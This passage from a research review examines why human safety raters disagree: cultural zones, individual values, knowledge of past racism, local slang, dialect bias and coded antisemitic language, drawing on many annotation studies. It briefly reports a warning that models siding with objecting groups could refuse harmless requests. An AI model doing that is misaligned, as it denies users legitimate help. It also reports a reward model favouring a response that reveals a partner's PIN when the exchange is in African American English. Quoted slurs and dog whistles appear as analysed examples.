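- For the traditional group, 5 of 5 gives Beta(6, 1). The same probability is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984.

The comment's score is the probability that a majority of the traditional group would call it harmful and a majority of the secular group wouldn't:

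0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one group has a score above 0.5. With more than two groups, the calculation multiplies in each other group's probability of calling the item safe. If a third group had split evenly over the comment about the Church, the comment's score would have halved to 0.49, too low to count as culturally sensitive.

Saakyan and colleagues could run this test on six of the datasets. On average it flagged 10.5% of the items, ranging from 3% in Severity to 14% in DIVE. (The NLPositionality figure, 11%, is one item out of nine.) Raising the cutoff score to 0.7 lowers the average to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 lowers it to 0.4%. Only about three of the 4,453 testable items in D3CODE score above 0.95. So if 0.98 is the right score for the comment about the Church, that comment is very unusual even among the sensitive items.

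Some of the 10% is probably due to chance. The test accepts groups with as few as three raters. If people in every country were evenly split on a comment and two groups of three rated it, the test would label the comment culturally sensitive about 22% of the time, because three people drawn from an evenly split population often lean one way. With a cutoff of 0.7, this would happen about 3% of the time. Most real items had more raters, and many don't split people evenly, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from the published rates. Running the test with raters assigned to groups at random would help show how many items it labels sensitive by chance.

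In most of the datasets, including D3CODE, the test also counts any rating above the bottom of the scale as harmful. So all five raters in the traditional group might have found the comment about the Church only slightly offensive.

Even if the 10% is taken at face value, a developer who leaves out one group may miss less than 10% of the items. In D3CODE, a developer would miss 289 items, or 6.5%, by leaving out raters from countries with traditional and survival values, and 12 items, or 0.3%, by leaving out those from countries with secular and survival values.

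Saakyan and colleagues call their figures a rough estimate. They point out that two scales can't capture a culture, that countries contain many cultures, and that one of their four groups combines Confucian and Orthodox European countries. They require each group to include some demographic variety where the data allow, but this doesn't fully separate culture from age, gender and ethnicity. They also warn that always siding with the group that calls an item unsafe could make models refuse harmless requests or censor people. A chatbot that never criticized the Catholic Church would be an example.

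### How a small average effect can hide a large one

Suppose raters from two countries judge 100 comments. On 98 of them, 30% of the raters from each country call the comment harmful. The other two comments contain a reference that people in the first country know well, and 90% of raters there call them harmful, compared with 10% in the second country. Across all 100 comments, raters from the first country say "harmful" 31.2% of the time and raters from the second 29.6% of the time. Someone comparing these averages would see almost no difference between the countries, but a developer who hired raters only in the second country would almost certainly pass the two comments containing the reference.

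The multilevel model also relies on averages, giving each zone a single number that it adds to every rating from that zone. It can represent a zone whose people rate everything a little higher, but not one whose people notice something in two comments out of a hundred that others miss. That difference goes mostly into the leftover term, which makes up about 56% of the variation in D3CODE, so a small zone effect doesn't show that knowledge gaps are rare. The size of the leftover term alone doesn't show that culture matters either, because the term also includes misclicks and purely personal reactions.

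Raters' race and sexuality may also matter more when the text concerns their own group. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Demographics* that earlier studies tended to find the strongest effects of raters' backgrounds in such cases, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. Maarten Sap and others deliberately chose texts about race and anti-Black prejudice for their well-known study of race and offensiveness. Researchers who use a general mixture of texts usually find much weaker effects.

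### Individuals differ more than countries do

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by D3CODE's creators that compared the same countries, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. The shares depend on the statistical model, and Saakyan and colleagues' analysis attributed only 22% to individuals, but in both analyses individuals accounted for far more of the variation than countries. A developer who hires one rater in Egypt and one in Canada will therefore learn mostly about those two people and little about their countries.

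Davani and colleagues thought moral values might partly explain why individuals differ so much, so they gave every rater a questionnaire on six of them. Two helped explain the differences between regions: care (not hurting people) and purity (avoiding degradation of the body or spirit). Within a country, someone who scored one point above the national average on care (on a scale from 1 to 5) rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

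This is some of the most direct evidence for the plural-values view, since the researchers measured people's values instead of inferring them from nationality. But 0.14 points on a five-point offensiveness scale is small, and most of the difference between individuals remains unexplained. Some people also choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which could produce part of the link between the two sets of answers. The study also didn't rule out an effect of a country's average concern for care. It estimated a larger effect there, 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

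Orlikowski and colleagues compared individuals with groups in another way, by training Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Their data contained about 148,000 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that showed only which ratings came from the same person.

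When the model had been given other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and raters' ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. Demographics hardly helped the model predict ratings by people whose ratings it hadn't been given.

The researchers then found that demographics had helped in the first test mainly with people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. For people with common combinations, the model gained little or nothing from demographics. So it had mostly learned how particular people rate rather than how groups such as women or older people do.

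All of these raters lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether country would have helped predict ratings. Its scoring also depends mostly on how well a model predicts ratings of typical texts. If being Hispanic mattered for five texts in a thousand, a model could ignore it and score almost as well.

For *PLURIHARMS*, a newer dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI model from 0 (completely harmless) to 100. They had generated requests of every degree of harmfulness and picked mostly borderline ones. Besides age and gender, they asked the raters about their values, empathy, politics, religion, knowledge of AI and experience of online abuse.

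Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. This comparison somewhat favors the request features, because a rater's age is the same for all 150 requests and so can't explain why she scores one higher than another. Even so, the long questionnaire predicted much less than one might have hoped.

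The traits that did matter give mixed support to the missing-knowledge view. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm scores. They may have recognized more, or they may have become less tolerant. People with more education gave lower scores. That needn't count against the view, because a chemistry degree, for example, doesn't teach the history of an insult. This is also a reason not to use education as a measure of relevant knowledge.

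### Unsteady raters and uneven scales

Individual raters differ partly because some of them score inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues overturned majority verdicts in the PluriHarms dataset by leaving out the most inconsistent raters. They judged inconsistency by how differently the same person scored requests with similar meanings. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

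The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The overturned verdicts covered 18.6% of the requests. This figure isn't really comparable to the 10% of items that Saakyan and colleagues' test picks out, because the two come from different procedures and PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, where a small shift in scores can easily change the majority.

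In PluriHarms, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters there seems unlikely to exclude some groups more than others. Whether removing them would improve the reward model is still an open question.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from missing knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater who scored the reactor requests was reacting to their wording. That may be right, but someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor has to judge mostly by the wording, and "ignoring alarms" sounds dangerous to anybody.

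Other raters score consistently but use the scale in their own way, and this can differ by group. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied the DIVE images, which ordinary raters had scored from 0 to 4 and trained reviewers had marked safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. For each group of raters, they tested whether higher scores went with a higher chance that the reviewers had marked an image unsafe, and whether the scores separated the unsafe images from the safe ones overall.

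Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure but about as well as everyone else on the second. Among East Asian raters, the chance that the reviewers had marked an image unsafe didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3. These raters could tell safe images from unsafe ones, but they used the middle of the scale differently from the reviewers. A developer who averages everyone's scores would miss this difference, because averaging treats every 3 as the same amount of harm.

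Mishra and colleagues also compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of the reviewers. Black raters' scores fitted worst on both measures, although they hadn't stood out in the comparison with the reviewers. The researchers suggest that the written guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. If so, the Black raters and the people who wrote the guidelines noticed harms that most raters missed. It's also possible that they cared more about harms that everyone noticed. Mishra and colleagues say their method can't explain why groups differ.

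Differences in scale use could also account for some of the culturally sensitive items. Of the 130 conversations that Saakyan and colleagues' test picked out in DICES-990, Indian raters alone called 107 unsafe. But Indian raters' odds of calling a conversation unsafe were nearly three times those of American raters in general. A group that calls conversations unsafe more readily will often be the only one to object to a borderline conversation, even if it has no special knowledge about that conversation.

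Davani and colleagues gave half of D3CODE's raters a one-sentence definition of "extremely offensive" language, and this only somewhat reduced the differences between regions. The vagueness of the word "offensive" probably isn't the main reason that regions differ, although one sentence may not have been enough to bring everyone to the same standard.

### Why country can't separate knowledge from values

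People who grow up in the same country learn much of the same history and absorb many of the same attitudes. Differences between cultural zones may also reflect both knowledge and values. The zones come from a survey of values, but people in a zone often share a religion, a language or a history, which affects what they know. In PRISM, the country where raters were born predicted their scores slightly better than the country where they lived. This fits the idea that something from childhood matters, but it could be knowledge or values, since children pick up both.

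The comment about the Catholic Church shows how hard it is to tell differences in values from differences in knowledge. Saakyan and colleagues attribute the split to differing reverence for religious institutions, which is probably the most likely explanation. But the split may also depend on what raters thought the comment was about. Someone who took it as a complaint about the Church's handling of child abuse might consider it fair, while someone who didn't connect it to the abuse would see only an insult to their religion. In that case, raters with more background knowledge would be less likely to call the comment harmful.

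Another of their examples, from CREHate, congratulates Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality & the grooming". Among raters from secular, self-expressive countries, 11 of 15 called it hateful. Among those from secular countries with survival values, one of five did. The other four may have agreed with the post, thought it rude but short of hateful, or not known that people use "grooming" to accuse gay people of preying on children. Any of these would produce the same vote. A developer who thought the raters lacked knowledge could explain the word and ask again, but one who thought they disapproved of homosexuality would have to decide whether their view should count. Saakyan and colleagues say the splits they found don't always match the groups' values in an obvious way.

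D3CODE comes closest to recording what raters didn't know, because it let them answer "I do not understand this message." Davani and colleagues found that raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China, Japan and Korea. All the comments were in English, so if the answer measured knowledge, people in English-speaking countries should have given it least often. Raters had to report excellent English to take part, so some who had learned it as a second language may have been reluctant to admit that they didn't understand a comment.

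The researchers removed these answers before comparing how offensive each region found the comments. Their comparison therefore covers only people who believed they had understood, including anyone who missed an insult without realizing it.

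## Whether knowing about past racism changes what people call racist

Some psychologists have tested people's knowledge of history directly instead of inferring it from their country or age. They were studying the Marley hypothesis, which is that White Americans see less racism around them than Black Americans do partly because they know less about past racism. This is the most direct evidence on whether historical knowledge affects what people recognize as harmful, but the surveys were about racism in society, and participants didn't rate AI outputs or try to identify coded insults.

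### A history test with made-up events

*The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013) compared White students at a midwestern university with Black students at two historically Black universities. The sample included 199 White and 74 Black students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. The work began as Jessica Nelson's dissertation, *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception* (2010), which reports it in more detail for a slightly larger group of 309 students.

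The students marked 30 statements about Black history true or false and said how certain they were. One true statement was that the US government hid syphilis diagnoses from Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and denied them treatment for forty years. Nelson made up others, such as the claim that a man named Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. The quiz also included true and false statements about Black Americans' achievements.

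Nelson added the made-up events because of a weakness in her earlier research. Black participants had known more than White participants about documented conspiracies against Black Americans, but anyone who suspected racism everywhere would also have done well on that test, just by saying "true" every time. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to measure how well people pick out a faint signal from background noise, separates the two. A person's hit rate is the share of true statements she calls true, and her false-alarm rate is the share of false statements she calls true. Her sensitivity, written d', is

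d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 30% becomes −0.524. A person with 80% hits and 30% false alarms has a d' of about 1.37, compared with 0 for pure guessing. Someone who answers "true" more often might have 90% hits and 50% false alarms, for a d' of about 1.28. That person correctly identifies more of the real events but is slightly worse at telling them from the invented ones.

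Nelson counted a "true" only if the student was at least moderately certain of it. On the statements about racism, the averages were:

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents marked true | 75% | 50% |
| False incidents marked true | 30% | 31% |
| Average d' | 1.44 | 0.62 |

The two groups fell for false incidents about equally often, so the Black students weren't just readier to say "true".

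The students also rated how much racism plays a role in 14 policies and events, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (certainly). Nine were systemic, such as high poverty rates among African Americans, Latinos and Native Americans. Five were isolated incidents, such as a restaurant server attending to all the White customers before the only person of color. Black students rated the systemic items 5.3 on average, and White students rated them 3.8. For the isolated incidents, the averages were 5.9 and 4.9.

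Knowledge predicted these ratings within each group too. Among White students, the correlation between knowing about past racism and seeing systemic racism was 0.29, so knowledge accounted for about 8% of the variation. That is more than the long questionnaire in PluriHarms explained, but the comparison favors Nelson's quiz because she averaged nine answers from each student, which removes much of the noise in a single rating.

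Knowing about Black inventors and astronauts was not clearly linked to seeing racism. This fits the missing-knowledge view that people need the relevant facts, not just an interest in the subject.

The quiz doesn't test only knowledge, however. One true statement is that American courts have historically given Black people longer sentences than White people for the same crimes, and one of the present-day items asks about the much harsher sentences for crack than for other cocaine. A student who believes that the justice system is racist would tend to say yes to both without knowing any history. A false statement puts the number of Black people lynched between 1870 and 1970 at under 200. Believing it means underestimating past racism, but the mistake presumably lowers a student's score as much as believing in the murder of Paul Ferguson would.

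### What mediation can show

To find out how much of the gap between Black and White students knowledge could account for, Nelson used mediation analysis. It splits the relationship between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that doesn't. For systemic racism the steps were as follows, with every number standardized so that 0 means no relationship:

1. Race predicted how much racism students saw, at 0.53.
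2. Race predicted knowledge of past racism, at 0.38.
3. Among students of the same race, knowledge predicted how much racism they saw, at 0.26.
4. Multiplying the second and third numbers gives the part that runs through knowledge: 0.38 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10.
5. The remaining 0.43 doesn't run through knowledge.

On these figures, knowledge accounts for about a fifth of the gap. For isolated incidents, the relationship with race fell by a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.27. So even if knowledge caused all of this difference, something else would explain most of the gap.

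But the calculation assumes that knowledge comes first. Seeing racism around them could instead lead people to read about its history. If we put Nelson's figures into the same formulas in that order, seeing racism accounts for about 44% of the gap in *knowledge*. The data fit both orders equally well, so we can't use mediation analysis to determine which is right.

There is decent evidence that attitudes affect which history people learn. In Nelson's data, White students who felt more pride in their race or their country knew less about past racism. For *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, Salter and Adams (2016) photographed Black History Month displays in 12 high schools and showed photographs of displays to White university students, who didn't know which schools they came from. The students gave displays from mostly White schools, which tended to celebrate achievements, an average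 of 3.8 for liking, compared with 2.9 for displays from schools with few White students, which had more content about racism. If teachers and librarians have similar tastes, their pupils will learn less about past racism without having chosen to avoid it.

Something else could also lead people both to know about past racism and to perceive racism. Parents who tell their daughter about segregation may also teach her how to interpret slow service at a restaurant, and her own experiences of discrimination might make her curious about history.

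People can also change their answers without learning anything. Nelson describes an experiment by Glenn Adams and others in which White participants first completed an exercise that made them feel good about themselves. They then saw more racism in the same kinds of events, and the gap between them and other participants shrank or disappeared. Some of them could presumably see the racism before the exercise but were uncomfortable saying so. If a developer gave such a rater a history lesson, it would not address that discomfort.

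### The same test in other places

In the 2013 paper, all the White students attended one university and the Black students attended two others. Historically Black universities often require courses in African American studies, so the gap in knowledge might have come from the curriculum. To address this, Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, tested Black and White students at a single, racially diverse university. White students again knew less about past racism, which helped explain why they saw less systemic racism.

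Strickhouser, Zell and Harris repeated the test twice at another institution, in another region. In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (2019), they report that the gap in knowledge between Black and White participants was far smaller than in the earlier studies and not statistically significant in either attempt. They also found no evidence that historical knowledge explained the difference in how much racism the two groups perceived.

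This is a real failure to replicate, but knowledge may still affect what people call racist. If both groups know about the same amount, knowledge can explain almost none of the racial gap, however strongly it affects what each person sees. The replications do show that race can be a poor guide to what people know. A developer who hired Black raters for their knowledge of American racism might gain a lot of it in one city and hardly any in another.

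In *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism*, Zell and Lesick (2022) surveyed 463 White Americans in two studies, so race could not explain differences between participants. They preregistered both studies, committing to a plan before collecting the data. Republicans knew less about past racism than Democrats and saw less racism in the present, in individual cases and in society. Knowledge accounted for a statistically significant part of the party difference in how much racism people saw in individual cases. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and a similar site, Prolific, so they probably resemble real rating pools more than students do.

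Zell told a reporter that the studies can't show whether knowledge affects perception, because the researchers didn't change what anybody knew (Dolan, 2022, *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism*). Zell suggested that the media Democrats follow may cover past racism more often. Those media presumably cover present racism more often too.

In the most recent US study, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) tested 205 Black and White participants on the history of voting rights. Among participants who identified strongly with their racial group, knowledge of this history helped account for the racial gap in perceived racism. So the role of knowledge seems to depend on how strongly people identify with their racial group, as well as where they live.

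### Teaching people some history

The best way to find out whether knowledge changes perception is to choose at random who learns something, as Nelson and others did before the 2013 paper. Some White participants read about the Tuskegee study and the FBI's illegal intimidation of Black leaders, others read about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, and a third group read nothing. The first group found a new conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible than either of the other groups did. Because the Watergate group also read about government misconduct, a general suspicion of the government is unlikely to explain the difference alone.

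In the second study in the paper by Bonam and colleagues, White participants heard a radio clip of the historian Richard Rothstein describing how racist housing policy helped to create Black ghettos. According to UC Santa Cruz, most said they had learned something new, and the participants then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did.

Salter and Adams gave 37 White students lists of 12 facts about American history. One group's list included five facts about barriers, such as the Supreme Court's ruling that Dred Scott, who was suing for his freedom, was property. Another group's list included five facts about achievements, such as Mae Jemison becoming the first Black woman in space. A control group's list hardly mentioned Black Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived racism averaged 4.7 in the barriers group, 4.0 in the achievements group and 3.9 in the control group.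 With only about a dozen students in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the pattern matches Nelson's finding that knowledge of achievements didn't predict seeing racism.

In *Historical Information and Beliefs About Racial Inequality*, Fang and White (2020) ran much larger experiments, with 702 and then 2,570 American adults. Some participants read three paragraphs about the National Housing Act of 1934, which allowed "redlining", the practice of marking Black neighborhoods as bad risks for mortgages. This raised the share who said that racial inequality is mainly due to discrimination by 17 percentage points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. The increase was larger among Republicans, at 23 points and then 10, so the text didn't just persuade people who already agreed with it. But the text also stated that discriminatory policies had left Black households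 in poorer neighborhoods, so some participants may only have been repeating what they had just read.

Another text in the same experiments covered the G.I. Bill, the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education and training but gave far more to White veterans. In the first experiment, reading it made Republicans more likely to blame inequality on discrimination, but also 11 points more likely to say that Black Americans have less inborn ability to learn. Fang and White tested how two texts affected belief in five possible causes of inequality across three political groups, so one or two odd results could easily occur by chance.

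In the second part of the study of voting by Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues, 243 people either learned about racism in past voting policies or were in a control group. The lesson worked best for Black and White participants who didn't identify strongly with their race. White participants who did identify strongly saw *less* racism after the lesson. This suggests that a history lesson could make some raters disagree more, but the strongly identifying White group must have been only a fraction of the 243, so researchers should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

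Almost nothing is known about how long these effects last. Callaghan, Harouni and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions*, found that people shown data on the wealth gap between Black and White Americans still gave higher estimates of it at least 18 months later. A story about one Black family had no such effect. The lasting effect of the data is encouraging, but people can remember the size of the gap without getting better at recognizing racism.

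### Other countries' histories

In Canada, researchers have mostly asked about the country's treatment of Indigenous people, including the residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families. In *What's Past Is Prologue*, Padgett (2023) had Canadians recruited through Prolific read about events that highlighted the suffering of marginalized groups. This didn't make them recognize more discrimination today or support more help for the groups. They may have had little to learn. In a related study, Canadians already considered events like the residential schools much more important than, for example, the law behind the country's public health care.

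Padgett also gave a history quiz to students at three Canadian universities. They were more likely to believe statements that reflected well on Canada, especially if they had a strong sense of Canadian identity. This also suggests that scores on history quizzes partly measure what people want to be true.

The title of another Canadian paper, *The more you know* (Neufeld, Starzyk and colleagues, 2021), states that knowledge of the residential schools increases empathy for Indigenous people. But a rater could feel great sympathy for the survivors of the schools and still fail to recognize that a joke refers to them.

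People may fully acknowledge past racism yet infer little from it about the present. In *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, students rated how strongly racism in laws and institutions affected Black South Africans. Their average rating was 8.8 for the apartheid years and 3.4 for today. Some of that drop is surely reasonable, because much has changed since apartheid. But the students knew apartheid was racist, so ignorance of that can't explain the low rating for today.

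### Better recognition or more suspicion

Together, the American experiments make it likely that learning about past racism can cause some people to see more racism now. It matters to developers whether these people also get better at telling what is racist from what isn't, and the experiments can't show that. Nelson used invented events to check the students' historical knowledge, but there was no similar check on their judgments of the present. Nobody knows whether the server in the restaurant was racist, so we can't tell whether a student who moves from 4 to 6 has become more accurate or only more suspicious.

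In the experiment on conspiracies, people may even have become less accurate. The conspiracy in Nelson's companion study was fictional, and if the one in the experiment was too, the people who had read true history became more willing to believe something false. Their reaction was still reasonable, since a new conspiracy is more plausible if there have been others. A similar shift may explain Bonam and colleagues' result. As Fang and White describe it, the clip about housing made people more certain that American media portray Black people in a racist way. Rothstein's account of mortgages contains little that would help anyone judge a television show, so the clip probably changed people's sense of how common racism is.

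The same could happen with raters. Suppose they flag 30% of coded antisemitic remarks and 10% of innocent remarks about banks. After a history lesson, they flag 60% and 30%. They catch twice as many antisemitic remarks, but their d' barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.78. A developer could get nearly the same result by telling them to flag anything slightly doubtful.

The lesson also changed beliefs about the causes of inequality more reliably than it changed attitudes. Fang and White measured racial resentment using statements such as one that Black people should work their way up "without any special favors". The housing text lowered resentment slightly in the first experiment, by an amount that could be due to chance, and had no clear overall effect in the second. If raters respond similarly, many will accept the history of an insult but keep their old view of how much it matters.

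Knowledge may matter more in rating than in these surveys because it can be more directly relevant to what is being judged. The Dred Scott case gives a student no specific information about why a server ignored a customer, but a rater who knows the old accusation about Jewish bankers has a direct clue to the remark about the banks.

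## Dialect, local knowledge and coded language

History quizzes measure what people know, but they don't test whether people can judge if a particular post is harmful. Other researchers have given people real posts that are hard to understand without some background. A rater who lacks that background can miss a harm, for example by mistaking a threat for a pose in a photograph, or see a harm that isn't there, such as by mistaking friendly slang for abuse.

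*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that automated moderation systems make both mistakes because they judge a message by how it looks instead of what it does. The paper cites a test of four older systems on harmless posts in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection. The systems accepted only about 18% to 40% of these posts, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. A human rater who lacks the background also has to rely mostly on how a message looks.

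### Two Chicago experts and two trained students

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared raters who had local knowledge with raters who had only training. The researchers collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 people in the online network of Gakirah Barnes, a teenage gang member in Chicago who died in 2014. Four raters marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

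Two of the raters were African Americans whom a local violence-prevention organization had chosen for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who worked for the organization. The researchers gave them no definitions because they wanted to learn from these experts what counted as aggression.

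The other two raters were social-work students in their early twenties, one African American and one White. Their training covered local history and gang rivalries. They then spent a week reading the profiles and posts of 20 of the users, and a trainer reviewed their first 100 labels.

| Label | How often each student applied it | How often each expert applied it | Correlation between students | Correlation between experts | Correlation between the pairs |
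|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 15.9% and 15.3% | 18.6% and 11.8% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 11.7% and 17.2% | 12.6% and 12.3% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters applied the label to exactly the same tweets. To compare the pairs, the researchers merged each pair's labels, counting a tweet if either member had marked it.

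The students did well on loss, where they agreed with each other more than the experts did, but they saw far less aggression than the experts. The published figures imply that both students called the same tweet aggressive only about 19 times, compared with nearly 190 times for both experts. Together the students caught about a quarter of the tweets that at least one expert considered aggressive. When the students and experts disagreed about whether a tweet was aggressive, the experts said it was about 95% of the time.

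When the researchers interviewed the experts about some of these tweets, the experts could often name a clue the students had missed. They distinguished "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows membership, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. The pairs disagreed about aggression in 42% of the tweets that showed a hand gesture, compared with 19% of all tweets. A gesture made no clear difference to whether the students saw aggression, and the students disagreed with each other mostly about visible handguns. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more raters without local knowledge probably wouldn't have revealed that the gestures mattered.

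Other clues were about loss. One expert recognized a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home. Both experts recognized the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed.

The study is also a small test of whether race can stand in for local knowledge. The African American student was the same race as both experts, but she saw aggression in less than 5% of tweets, much like her White colleague. Results from one person can't settle the question, but they fit the idea that knowing the neighbourhood mattered more than race.

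Knowledge may not explain the whole difference, however. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been quicker to see aggression because missing a real threat could lead to the death of somebody they knew. The students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype about young Black people. Both would be differences in values. The experts also admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. They differed from each other by seven percentage points on aggression, so another pair of experts might have given quite different results. The researchers had no independent record of which tweets were real threats.

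Disagreements also went the other way. When a picture showed a joint and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students nearly always labelled it and the experts didn't. The experts surely knew what a joint was, so they probably thought it less worth labelling. A clearer case of missing knowledge is "asl", which these users wrote for "as hell". The students sometimes misread it, and they disagreed about substance use in four of the seven tweets that contained it.

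Misreadings like these can seriously harm people outside a study. Patton and colleagues mention a Black student who lost his place at Yale because pictures on his Facebook profile looked to others like signs of gang involvement.

### When ordinary speech looks offensive

The best-known research on false alarms concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use at least some of the time. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined about 125,000 tweets from two collections labelled by crowd workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and found that tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

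Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of White users. The crowd workers had labelled all of these tweets inoffensive, so the classifier exaggerated their tendency to label African American English offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

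The correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. The researchers behind the first collection had gathered tweets by starting from a list of hate-speech terms, so the tweets in each dialect may have differed in more than dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also learned its likely dialect, and a third group was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

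| What raters learned | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop in personal offence among raters who were told the dialect could be due to chance, but the other three drops are too large for that. So a single fact about a tweet's author can change what raters call offensive. It is less clear whether the raters understood the tweets better, because nobody explained the words to them. Three-quarters of the raters were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also did not independently check whether the tweets raters stopped flagging were harmless.

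A later study by Maarten Sap and others suggests that raters' attitudes also matter. As Sabadin and colleagues describe it, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Teaching these raters more vocabulary might not have done much to correct those mistakes.

Newer studies have found that reward models themselves have problems with African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used a set of rules to translate pairs of responses into the dialect, then tested whether 17 reward models still scored the response known to be better higher than the other. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 12 models. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored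 a refusal higher than a response that gave a PIN, but it scored the PIN response higher when the exchange was in African American English. A reward model that handles a dialect badly can therefore also fail to mark down harmful responses in that dialect.

Mire and colleagues think the cause may partly be that preference data contains little African American English, which would be a gap in the data even if every rater knew the dialect well. Another possible cause is that the translations read oddly. When the researchers used real tweets and speech instead, nine reward models scored the original African American English higher than a mainstream version, and six scored it lower.

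AI models now do some rating themselves, and they show a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two versions of the same 20 invented messages. Eighteen models called the African American English version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was nine percentage points. The sample is small, but the results were strikingly consistent across models. Most of the models could presumably explain the dialect's grammar, so ignorance seems an unlikely cause. Törnberg attributes the bias to the low regard for the dialect in the models' training text.

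### How a coded insult works

Coded language often causes the opposite mistake, because its wording gives an uninformed rater no reason to object. Researchers call such an expression a dog whistle. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, give the example of a post on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, about a petition to "end dual citizens from serving in us and state governments". It works like this:

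1. People have questioned Jews' loyalty to the countries they live in for centuries. A recent version of the accusation is that all American Jews are also citizens of Israel.
2. The writer says "dual citizens" instead of "Jews".
3. Readers who believe the accusation take the post as a call to remove Jews from government. They can also tell that the writer is one of them.
4. Everyone else sees a complaint about citizenship rules.
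5. If somebody objects, the writer can insist that it was only about citizenship rules.

A rater doesn't have to share the belief to recognize the insult, but she does have to know that the accusation exists.

Even a rater who knows the history can't be sure what a particular writer meant, since some people sincerely object to dual citizenship. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, most of them American. It includes "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", but Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that people mostly use these words with no antisemitic meaning. To judge a remark like "You know which families really run the banks", a rater may also need to know who said it and what came before.

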